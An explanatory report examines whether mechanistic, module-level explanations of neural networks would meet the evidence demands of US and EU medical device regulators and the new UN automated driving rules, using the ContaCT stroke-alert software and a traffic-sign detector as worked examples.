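# Whether Mechanistic Module-Level Explanations Would Satisfy Regulators of Safety-Critical AI

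## Background: learned components, their regulators and explanations of their parts

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose its general form, usually a neural network, and the training procedure. Training then sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the component does with any given input. There may be millions or billions of them. Medical devices and vehicles increasingly contain such components, and public authorities have to judge whether these products are safe enough to use.

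With ordinary software, an assessor can ask the manufacturer which lines of code carry out a given function, but nobody wrote such lines for a trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Whether its results would satisfy a medical or automotive regulator depends partly on what the regulator wants explained, and people use the word "explanation" for several different things.

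### A stroke alert and a sign detector

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in a large artery in the brain and a common cause of stroke. In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT, Viz.ai's program that looks for these blockages in CT angiograms, which are scans that use an injected dye to show blood vessels. According to FDA, the program sends a text notification to a specialist when it finds a suspected blockage. Radiologists still read every scan, so the program can only bring the specialist in earlier.

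The FDA's decision summary, which the firm Innolitics republishes as *DEN170073*, describes a test on 300 scans, half of them with a blockage. The program flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage and correctly passed over 89.6% of those without. In 44 of the correctly flagged cases, the alert went out an average of about 7 minutes after the scan, compared with about 59 minutes by the usual route. Viz.ai later renamed the product Viz LVO. In a 2022 record, also on Innolitics' site, the company calls the algorithm "locked", meaning it does not keep learning in use.

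The automotive example is a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. For each image it returns boxes, each with a label such as "stop" and a confidence score, and other software in the vehicle decides when to brake. In a report to Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency for vehicle safety, divides automated driving into perception, path planning and control (NHTSA, 2026). A sign detector belongs to perception. When the car drives itself, nobody reviews the detector's output as a radiologist would review a medical network's. If the detector misses a stop sign, the only safeguards are those the engineers built in, such as a digital map.

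Such a detector is trained on many labelled pictures. Training finds cues that separate stop signs from everything else, without engineers specifying what a stop sign looks like. Some of those cues may be shortcuts, which predict the right answer in the training data but not in real use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A sign detector could likewise score well by relying on the pole under the sign, then miss a stop sign held by a road worker. Test scores alone may not expose this problem. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers on every test image while one relies on robust properties and the other on brittle ones.

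### What engineers have to show

Verification means showing that an item meets its written requirements. If the sign detector must find 99 of 100 stop signs at 50 metres in daylight (an invented figure), a test on suitable images can verify that it does.

Validation means showing that the finished product does what its users need in its intended conditions. A detector can pass verification and still fail validation, for example because the requirement left out signs half covered in snow. This failure is common with learned components, since the training data and the requirement can omit the same cases.

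Traceability is the set of recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the part of the design that addresses it and the test that checks it. Viz.ai gave FDA a matrix of such links. For each hazardous event, the company listed the severity, probability, causes and method of control, and the matrix linked each control to the test that verified it. An assessor can follow the links from a hazard to the design and tests, or from a test back to the hazard or requirement it checks.

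A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes safety cases as central to the new United Nations rules for automated driving. Each case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer might claim that its car stops at stop signs throughout its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The argument would divide that claim into seeing the sign, deciding to stop and braking in time, each needing its own evidence.

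### Three things people call an explanation

In the plainest sense, an explanation describes the whole product to its users. FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because reports from practice suggested that some of them did not know what stroke-flagging software was for. The letter reminds them that the software only flags scans, that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage, and that a given product may not cover every artery in the brain. A hospital can act on this information without knowing anything about neural networks.

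People also use "explanation" for the reason behind one output, such as why a program flagged a patient's scan. A common technique computes a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the result. Barez and colleagues class such techniques as input attribution, which identifies the inputs that matter but leaves out the computation that connects them to the output. The US regulation for software that flags scans, section 892.2080 in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), defines the device as one that does not direct the user to any location in the original image. So FDA created this class of device without expecting it to show doctors a reason for each alert. Software in a neighbouring class does mark the suspicious spot. FDA treats the marked location as another output that can be wrong, and the manufacturer must test its accuracy.

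In the most demanding sense, an explanation is an account of a model's internal computation. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision from explaining how it solves a whole class of problems, and they reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the latter. Barez and colleagues also require researchers to intervene on the network's internals, for instance by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part to see how the output changes. They do not consider a correlation between internal activity and output sufficient.

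Having one of these does not give the others. A neurologist who has read FDA's letter knows that the software can miss a blockage, but not why it flagged the scan on the screen. Suppose an engineer then produces a heat map with a bright patch over the left middle cerebral artery. One would expect that patch whether the program had measured the artery and found it cut short or had reacted to a streak in the image at the same place. The map also does not show which arteries the product covers or what will happen with the next patient.

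An account of the computation explains the most, because someone can run its steps on a single scan and see where the alert came from. But it would not include the intended use, which the manufacturer and FDA settle between them, or the 87.8% figure, which depends as much on the patients as on the program.

Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a case where the difference between a reason and a computation mattered. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential region does not explain why the writing influenced the model more than the fruit did. Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict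 in other images. The case is relevant to a sign detector, which works in streets full of writing. It is weaker as an argument against testing. A tester who thought of sticking labels on objects would have found the same failure without knowing about the neurons, although the internal account gave a reason to try that test.

### Designed and discovered modules

A module-level explanation describes what one internal part of a network computes and how that contributes to the output. Engineers have long explained the parts of systems, and the value of such an explanation depends largely on where the parts come from.

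A designed module is a part with a function and an interface that engineers fixed in advance. FDA's summary of ContaCT, in the copy at Innolitics, reads as a chain of them:

1. The program picks out the usable scans and checks that the dye is visible and that no metal, such as an aneurysm clip, disturbs the image.
2. It removes the skull from the image and aligns what remains.
3. It finds the large vessels and traces their outlines.
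4. It measures how far the dye-filled stretch extends and compares the result with a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. If the stretch falls short of the threshold, the program sends an alert.

An engineer can inspect the input and output of each step. To check the third step, one could compare its output with vessels that radiologists have outlined by hand on a hundred scans. But a designed module may itself be a learned component. Viz.ai trained its algorithm on scans from several facilities and used one phase of that training to optimise the threshold in the fourth step. It is unclear from the published summary whether a neural network traces the vessels in the third step. If one does, "this part traces vessels" describes what the engineers intended and the tests confirmed, but does not explain how the network traces them.

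A discovered module is a part of a network that researchers identify after training and assign a function to. Kästner and Crook draw the underlying distinction between the architecture that programmers specify before training and the structure that emerges during it. A different stroke product, for example, might be a single network that takes in a scan and returns "alert" or "no alert". It might contain a group of units that tracks the length of the dye-filled vessel, even though nobody designed that group and no design document mentions it.

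Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for finding such a part: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Even the first step is difficult, because single neurons, the obvious units, often respond to several unrelated things, and so do larger building blocks. Researchers therefore have to propose where a module begins and ends as well as what it does. The function they find may also be unlike anything an engineer would have written. For example, one small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

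Evidence about what a discovered module does can be weaker than it looks. If researchers switch off the group of units in the imaginary stroke network and the alerts stop, the group may well measure vessel length, but it may also just carry a signal that every later part of the network needs. Barez and colleagues warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism. This matters a good deal to a regulator because, for a designed module, the manufacturer can at least produce the specification it was built to meet.

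### Who decides

Some authorities decide whether a product can go on sale, as FDA does for devices like ContaCT. The European Union and Japan use type approval for vehicles, in which an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The EU's rules for automated driving, on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to supply documentation as well as pass tests because the systems are so complex. A UN forum adopted common rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for type-approval countries is not yet in force. Under a UN notification of 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member parties object within six months.

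Manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without advance government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects and orders recalls. Owens, then the agency's deputy head, described this system in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*. The standards mostly assume a human driver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). The US belongs to a parallel UN agreement, but rules under it take effect only through each country's own process, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

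Where an authority approves systems in advance, a manufacturer would include an explanation of a network's parts in the file it submits to persuade an assessor. Under self-certification, the first official to read that explanation may be an investigator trying to find out why a car drove through a stop sign.

### Required, admissible, sufficient

Asking whether module-level explanations "would satisfy" a regulator runs together three questions that can have different answers.

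One question is whether any rule requires a mechanistic explanation of a model's modules. Section 892.2080 in the eCFR requires the manufacturer of stroke-flagging software to describe "each major component or block" of its algorithms. That phrase easily covers a chain of designed modules, but it is much less clear whether it also covers parts discovered inside a single trained network.

Another question is whether the account is admissible, meaning that a manufacturer may offer it as evidence and an assessor would give it some weight. A safety case allows for this, since it does not limit the manufacturer to a fixed list of tests. How much weight the account deserves depends on its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes, and on whether such knowledge makes products safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

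The last question is whether the account could be sufficient alone. The regulation for stroke software lists the description of the algorithm and the results of performance testing as separate items, so one cannot replace the other. Kästner and Crook think safety requires understanding how a network works as a whole, but even they present this understanding as a complement to testing. An account might still be enough to support a narrower claim within a larger argument, such as that a sign detector does not rely on the pole.

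## What a medical device submission must contain

A manufacturer that wants to sell a device with a learned component in the United States sends FDA a marketing submission. The contents FDA expects depend on the route to market and on guidance that covers all routes.

### Three routes to the US market

The 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is for a device that resembles one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer must show that the two are "substantially equivalent". FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) allows the predicate to be a device without AI, provided that, among other conditions, the intended use is the same and the new device does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network can therefore count as equivalent to a hand-written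 program, even though the two have almost nothing in common inside.

A device of low to moderate risk with no predicate can take the De Novo route, as ContaCT did. When FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device and can attach special controls, which are binding requirements for every later device of that kind. One such control requires a description of "each major component or block" of the algorithm. When FDA authorised ContaCT, it noted that later stroke-flagging programs could use the 510(k) route.

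FDA is still adding classes of this sort. On 30 November 2026 it published orders for two more kinds of analysis software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One kind analyses images from a camera the patient swallows, and its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer cannot rely on a predicate and must use evidence about the device itself to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA can attach conditions to its approval.

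### The status of the 2025 draft

The draft guidance, which FDA issued on 7 January 2025, is the fullest statement of what the agency's reviewers want to know about a learned component. It is not final, and FDA's site marks it "Not for implementation". The agency's device centre had put the final version on the lower of two priority lists in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the centre moved it to its top priorities for the next twelve months.

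Finalising the draft guidance would not make it law. FDA uses "should" in guidance for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. But the agency based the draft on its experience reviewing these devices and can ask for more information during any review, so a manufacturer that ignores the draft should probably expect questions.

### Describing the model

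FDA wants the description of the algorithms and models to be detailed enough to "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". For each model, the manufacturer should give:

- its inputs and outputs, its architecture and its parameters
- its features, how the engineers selected them, and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces
- the training method and its settings, including any earlier model that the engineers started from
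- how they set any threshold, and how they calibrated the output
- any processing of the data before it enters the model or after it leaves

If a device combines several models, FDA suggests a diagram of how their outputs produce the output of the device.

This demanding list describes how to build a network. A practitioner could follow it, train an equivalent network and still have no idea what any internal part of that network computes. The list includes "features", but FDA puts them next to the process for selecting them, which suggests the older meaning of input variables that engineers choose, such as a patient's age or the width of a peak in a heart trace. In interpretability research, a feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some property of the input. Nobody selects those patterns in a trained network the way engineers select input variables, so FDA's use of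 the word is probably not a demand for mechanistic interpretability.

The diagram of several models is the closest thing in the draft to a module-level explanation. It covers only designed modules, so if a product used one large network, the diagram would show that network as a single box.

FDA writes that in an AI-enabled device "the model is part of the mechanism of action", which is close to the language interpretability researchers use. It concludes that it needs a clear account of how the manufacturer collected, processed, labelled, stored and used the data. It does not go on to ask for an explanation of the mechanism.

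### Data and tests

FDA explains that a model's performance depends heavily on its training data, and that a test is only as good as the test data. It gives examples of shortcuts a model may learn. If every diseased patient in the training set was imaged on the same scanner, or if the melanoma photographs include a ruler, the model may learn to recognise the scanner or the ruler instead of the disease. If the test data contain the same flaw, the model will appear accurate.

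FDA therefore asks the manufacturer to keep the test data away from the developers and, in general, to collect the data from different clinical sites than the training data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The submission should also explain the reference standard, meaning the best available truth against which the test scores each case. If clinicians set that standard, FDA wants to know how many there were, what they saw, and how much they disagreed. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, said at a 2026 conference that developers should validate an algorithm in the population it will serve (MedTech Dive, 2026).

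The manufacturer has to set the study protocol and the criteria for success before the test. It then reports results for the whole population and for subgroups, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, because a good average can hide poor performance in some groups of patients. FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistically firm conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group.

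FDA acknowledges several times in the draft that networks are opaque. It warns that a model may wrongly rely on demographic information, and that this is hard to spot when humans can't interpret the variables a complex model uses. Its remedy is better test data. An interpretability researcher would say that one could also examine the model's internals, particularly where the test data have the same flaw as the training data. FDA neither rules this out nor asks for it in the draft.

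FDA does want a test of a single part in one case. Some products contain a quality-control step that rejects poor images before they reach the main model. If the rejected images are the difficult ones, the step makes the main model look better than it is. In an invented example, a product receives images from 1,000 patients with a skin disease, rejects 100 and recognises the disease in 810 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it finds, appears to be 90%, but it falls to 81% if the model would have failed on every rejected image. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and doing this worst-case calculation. Both require knowing where the step sits and what it passes on, but not how it tells a good image from a bad one.

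For a device that helps a person make decisions, FDA may also want evidence of how well the person and the device perform together. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same kind of images with and without the device. These studies are usually the main evidence for imaging products that aid clinical decisions, because a model that performs well on its own may still mislead the doctor who uses it.

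Machine learning engineers often use "validation" for the tuning they do during development. FDA asks them not to use the word this way in a submission and to reserve it for evidence about the device in its intended use.

### Risks, labels and monitoring

The risk management file contains most of the submission's traceability. It serves the same purpose as the matrix that Viz.ai gave FDA, and it must cover hazards in normal use and in fault conditions. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software development, extends this tracing, from hazard to control to test, to the parts of the software.

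Opacity is itself a hazard that belongs in this file. FDA notes that users may not easily understand the logic behind an output and may misuse the device as a result. The manufacturer can control that risk through screen design, labelling and training, and can test whether users understood. But FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be an adequate control by itself. Discovering a fault in the network's internals would presumably not be adequate by itself either, because a manufacturer that proved its network relied on the brand of scanner would still have a network with that fault.

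The label should state that the device uses AI and explain its inputs, what its output means, and how far it automates the task. It should also describe the development data, the test results, including those for subgroups, and the known limitations. For the model itself, FDA asks only for a high-level description of the methods and architecture.

FDA discusses explanations of single outputs, such as heat maps, in an appendix on transparency. It thinks they can increase a user's confidence in an output, but warns that badly designed ones could "significantly mislead users", so it advises manufacturers to test any they include. That advice concerns what users see and do, and a heat map could pass a test with users without matching the network's computation.

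After sale, performance may drift as patients, equipment or clinical habits change. What FDA requires here depends on the route:

- For a 510(k), it generally does not require a monitoring plan unless the special controls for that kind of device include one.
- For a De Novo request, it may make monitoring a special control, which then binds later devices too.
- For premarket approval, it may make monitoring a condition.

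A monitoring plan should describe how the manufacturer will detect and respond to changes in inputs and performance. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how manufacturers can get advance authorisation for model changes they foresee.

### Two public summaries

ContaCT shows what this evidence looked like for a real device. The entries on Innolitics' site give the following picture:

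- **Design:** a retrospective study, in which the program worked alone on stored scans. Neuro-radiologists set the reference standard, and where they disagreed another one gave an opinion to settle the case by majority.
- **Sample:** 300 CT angiograms. The comparison of notification times started from a subset of 85 cases at two sites.
- **Sensitivity:** 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.2% to 92.5%.
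- **Specificity**, the share of scans without a blockage that the program correctly passed over: 89.6%, with an interval from 83.7% to 93.9%.
- **Internals:** the chain of designed modules, but no account of the computation inside a trained network.

Viz.ai did not run a reader study. Its reason was that the program gives no diagnostic output apart from the notification.

The program would miss nearly one blockage in five if its sensitivity were at the bottom of the interval, and about one in thirteen if it were at the top. The proportion of alerts that are false depends on how common blockages are. Half the scans in the study had one, but if only one in ten did at some hospital (again an invented figure), the program would flag about 88 of the 100 blockages in 1,000 scans and raise about 94 false alerts.

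FDA's draft also includes a fictional example summary for manufacturers. The device in it screens for "Disease X" using a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its makers trained it on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks and tested it on data from 25,000 patients in five health systems. They had to show, with 95% confidence intervals, a sensitivity of at least 75% and a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of at least 50%. The device reached a sensitivity of 84%, a positive predictive value of 55% and a specificity of 83%.

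The example then restates these results for readers without statistical training. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the device would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136. The example also breaks down the results by race, age group, recording device and hospital. Sensitivity falls to 82.1% in patients over 79, and positive predictive value ranges from 51.4% to 57.9% across hospitals.

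The summary gives pages of results but describes the network's internals in only three words, "Convolutional Neural Network", the name of a common type of architecture. FDA's reviewers see more than this, since public summaries leave out trade secrets and the confidential file should contain the full details of how the network was built. Still, this summary shows what FDA considers a good one, and the agency did not think the public needed to know what the network's parts do.

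### When a clinician must be able to review the basis

Congress made explanation matter in a different way in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act removes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so that it needs no submission at all. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance on this exemption, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

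1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

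The fourth condition is the closest US law comes to a right to an explanation in this field, but it helps define which software FDA regulates as a device and is not a requirement for devices. ContaCT fails the first condition because it analyses scans, so it would remain a device even if Viz.ai published a complete and correct account of every unit in its network.

For software that can qualify, the expected basis is fairly modest. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review also lists relevant information about the particular patient and anything known or unknown that the clinician should take into account.

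One of FDA's examples is a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A doctor can see all four inputs, check whether the patient resembles the people in the validation study, and compare the estimate with her own judgement. A diagram of the units that combine blood pressure with smoking history would probably add little. It might help if it yielded a statement she could check, for example that the program stops counting smoking after ten years without a cigarette. So a mechanistic account could contribute to the basis, but someone would first have to translate it into statements a doctor can check.

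FDA replaced the 2022 version of this guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and revised it again on 29 January. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final. The agency did not seek public comment on the first revision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

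FDA still reads the third condition as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition. It now considers time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. The cardiovascular program would stay under FDA's oversight if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

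The length of an explanation matters as well as its accuracy. A doctor with two minutes cannot review a long explanation, even a faithful one, and a short list of inputs may serve her better.

### International principles

FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators adopted its own version in 2025. The seventh of the original ten is the one that bears on explanation. It emphasizes the performance of the "Human-AI team" over that of the model in isolation, and it covers how well people can interpret the model's outputs, but not the units inside the model that produce them.

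The same three agencies published principles on transparency in 2024. These define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of the model's "logic", meaning how it reached a result. They include the logic in the information to communicate to users when it is available, implying that for many networks it is not. Neither set of principles is binding. They reach manufacturers mainly through FDA's draft guidance, which draws on both and also only makes recommendations.

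The MHRA has also examined explainability in its AI Airlock, a sandbox where the regulator and manufacturers work through regulatory problems on real products. A sandbox can shape later rules, but it places no duty on manufacturers outside it.

Regulators have not decided how to handle generative AI. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based", which suggests that FDA would judge these devices by what they can do. US and UK officials were still discussing suitable frameworks at an October conference, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

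### The European Union's two laws

In the EU, the medical device regulation of 2017 already applies to learned components. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation, and for most diagnostic software a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess devices) reviews it. Annex I requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. Developers must follow the state of the art in life cycle management, risk management, verification and validation. Annex II requires a basic form of traceability, in which the manufacturer matches each applicable safety requirement to the document that proves compliance.

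Annex II also calls for the device's principles of operation. This phrase covers every device from a hip implant to a scanner, and a general description of the method would fit it just as well as an explanation of the network.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must review. Four of its articles are relevant here.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The manufacturer must also explain how software components build on or feed into each other. Of the legal texts in either jurisdiction, Annex IV could most plausibly be read as requiring information about a model's internals. However, "parameters" appears alongside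 the design choices, so it more plausibly refers to quantities the designers worked with than to the network's trained weights. There may be millions of weights, so nobody could comply if the word meant those. "Software components" likewise fits modules that engineers designed better than modules discovered inside a trained network.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for the hospital or other deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output with the tools available, and disregard or override that output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must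 state the system's accuracy. None of the four expressly requires an account of what the parts of a trained network compute. A notified body could still ask for more detail on the "general logic" of a particular device, and the wording would partly support that request.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, manufacturers can put the documentation for both laws in one file. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly, so manufacturers may never have to meet Annex IV in its present form.

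### The demands side by side

The table sorts the demands by what they mainly require. "Explanation" covers any account of how the product or its model works, including those meant only for users.

| Demand | Origin and force | Kind | What it asks about internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe each major component or block of the algorithm | US special control for stroke-flagging software; binding | Explanation | Designed modules; unclear for discovered ones |
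| Describe the model in enough detail to build an equivalent | FDA draft; recommended | Explanation | Architecture, parameters and training, but not what the parts compute |
| Document the data and keep test data independent | FDA draft; recommended | Validation | Nothing |
| Report performance overall and by subgroup | FDA draft; recommended | Validation | Nothing |
| Check which cases a quality-control step rejects | FDA draft; recommended | Validation | The effect of one designed module |
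| Link hazards to controls in a risk file | FDA draft; recommended | Traceability | Nothing specific to the network |
| Tell users about inputs, outputs, data and limits | FDA draft; recommended, alongside binding labelling rules | Explanation | A high-level description of the architecture |
| Test any explanation tool shown to users | FDA draft; recommended | Validation | Nothing, unless the maker offers such a tool |
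| Monitor performance after sale | Depends on the US route | Validation | Nothing |
| Let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation | Cures Act; a condition for exemption from device rules | Explanation | Inputs, development and validation in plain language |
| Communicate the model's logic when available | 2024 transparency principles; not binding | Explanation | The logic, if the maker can state it |
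| Verify and validate software, and match requirements to evidence | EU medical device regulation; binding | Validation and traceability | Principles of operation in general terms |
| Document general logic, design choices and components | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV; binding from August 2028 | Explanation | Possibly some account of internals, most naturally of designed modules |
| Make outputs interpretable and oversight possible | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14; binding from August 2028 | Explanation | What a user needs to interpret the output |
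| Achieve and declare appropriate accuracy | AI Act, Article 15; binding from August 2028 | Validation | Nothing |

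## What a vehicle approval must contain

Rules for automated vehicles are newer than those for medical devices and depend more on the manufacturer's organisation and reasoning. The main texts are United Nations Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

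### Similar rules for two legal systems

Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The proposal, UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption, but the period for objections to Regulation No. 185 runs until the end of January 2027.

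GTR 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the US and China. China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan developed the regulation together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start adopting all or part of the text into national law, and should notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot.

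An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

A rule for brakes can prescribe a speed, a road surface and a maximum stopping distance, but nobody can write such a test for everything that happens in traffic. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks.

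### What the manufacturer has to show

A safety management system is how a company organises itself to find and control risks. It determines, for example, who may stop a release and how engineers report hazards. It must cover the whole life of the driving system, and UN News reports that it must also undergo an audit. In principle, a manufacturer could do well in this audit with a network that nobody understands, provided it has good procedures for managing that lack of understanding.

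The safety case contains the argument about the product itself. Sidley contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line performance metric. The manufacturer has to choose many of its own claims, which determine the evidence it needs. It might claim that its sign detector finds stop signs held by road workers, and support this with track tests, fleet recordings or an analysis of what the network's parts respond to. The assessor may find any of this evidence unconvincing.

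The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. Simulation can cover far more cases than the physical tests, but its results count only if the simulator is credible. One way to check this is to carry out the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. This is harder for learned perception than for brakes, because a network may respond to the grain or glare of a real camera image. If the simulator does not reproduce these, a simulated stop sign could be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

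The draft of Regulation No. 185 also listed behaviours of others on the road. When experts reviewed it in May 2026, they noted that an annex described animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to UNECE. An organisation called Sentient Futures wanted the definition of "other road user" to include animals, and some of the experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Engineers can use such a list to see which situations to prepare for, but it does not cover how the network recognises a deer.

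After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles' performance and report to the authority. A data storage system in each vehicle records safety-relevant data. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that might give early warning of trouble. Researchers took 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers, and tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle documents. This means that someone using that distance to tell a random crash from a random stretch of normal driving would pick the crash about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Time to collision scored 0.832.

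Both measures describe how the car moves, so an authority could track them across a fleet without access to the networks. But they come from human driving, and a learned driving system may have different warning signs.

### The guidance for assessors

These rules are general and leave a lot to the assessor's judgement, so the forum has drafted a Guidance and Interpretation Document to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply them consistently. An early version, UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text in a table. The latest version, dated 13 November 2026, went to the forum's session that month. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

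UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a May draft, states that the document is not meant to create new obligations. It will probably still shape what manufacturers submit, much as FDA's guidance does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the November version covers driving in normal, critical and failure situations, safety management system processes, test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after sale.

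Proposals for its wording show how specific the advice on evidence can be. In one that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority checks that the manufacturer's safety policy contains:

- its principles and objectives
- a recognition of the risks of automated driving throughout the life cycle
- the organisation's structure and its arrangements for safety governance
- evidence of commitment to safety
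- the ways in which the company engages its people in a culture of safety

Other proposals cover training plans, channels for sharing information, and the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety. An assessor can look for all of these in the company's records without any knowledge of machine learning.

The proposed wording on the human benchmark is more demanding. The manufacturer should explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, and take national differences into account. Under the guidance, it may model a reference driver, describe the right behaviour directly or combine approaches, with no presumption that any of these is better.

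Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference driver is a careful human travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 13.9 metres before the brakes act and another 13.9²/(2 × 7), or 13.8 metres, before it stops, for a total of 27.7 metres. An automated car should then be able to avoid a pedestrian who steps out 28 metres ahead. To check this, an assessor needs a record of the car's speed and position. If the car hits a test dummy, it fails, though an account of the network might help explain why.

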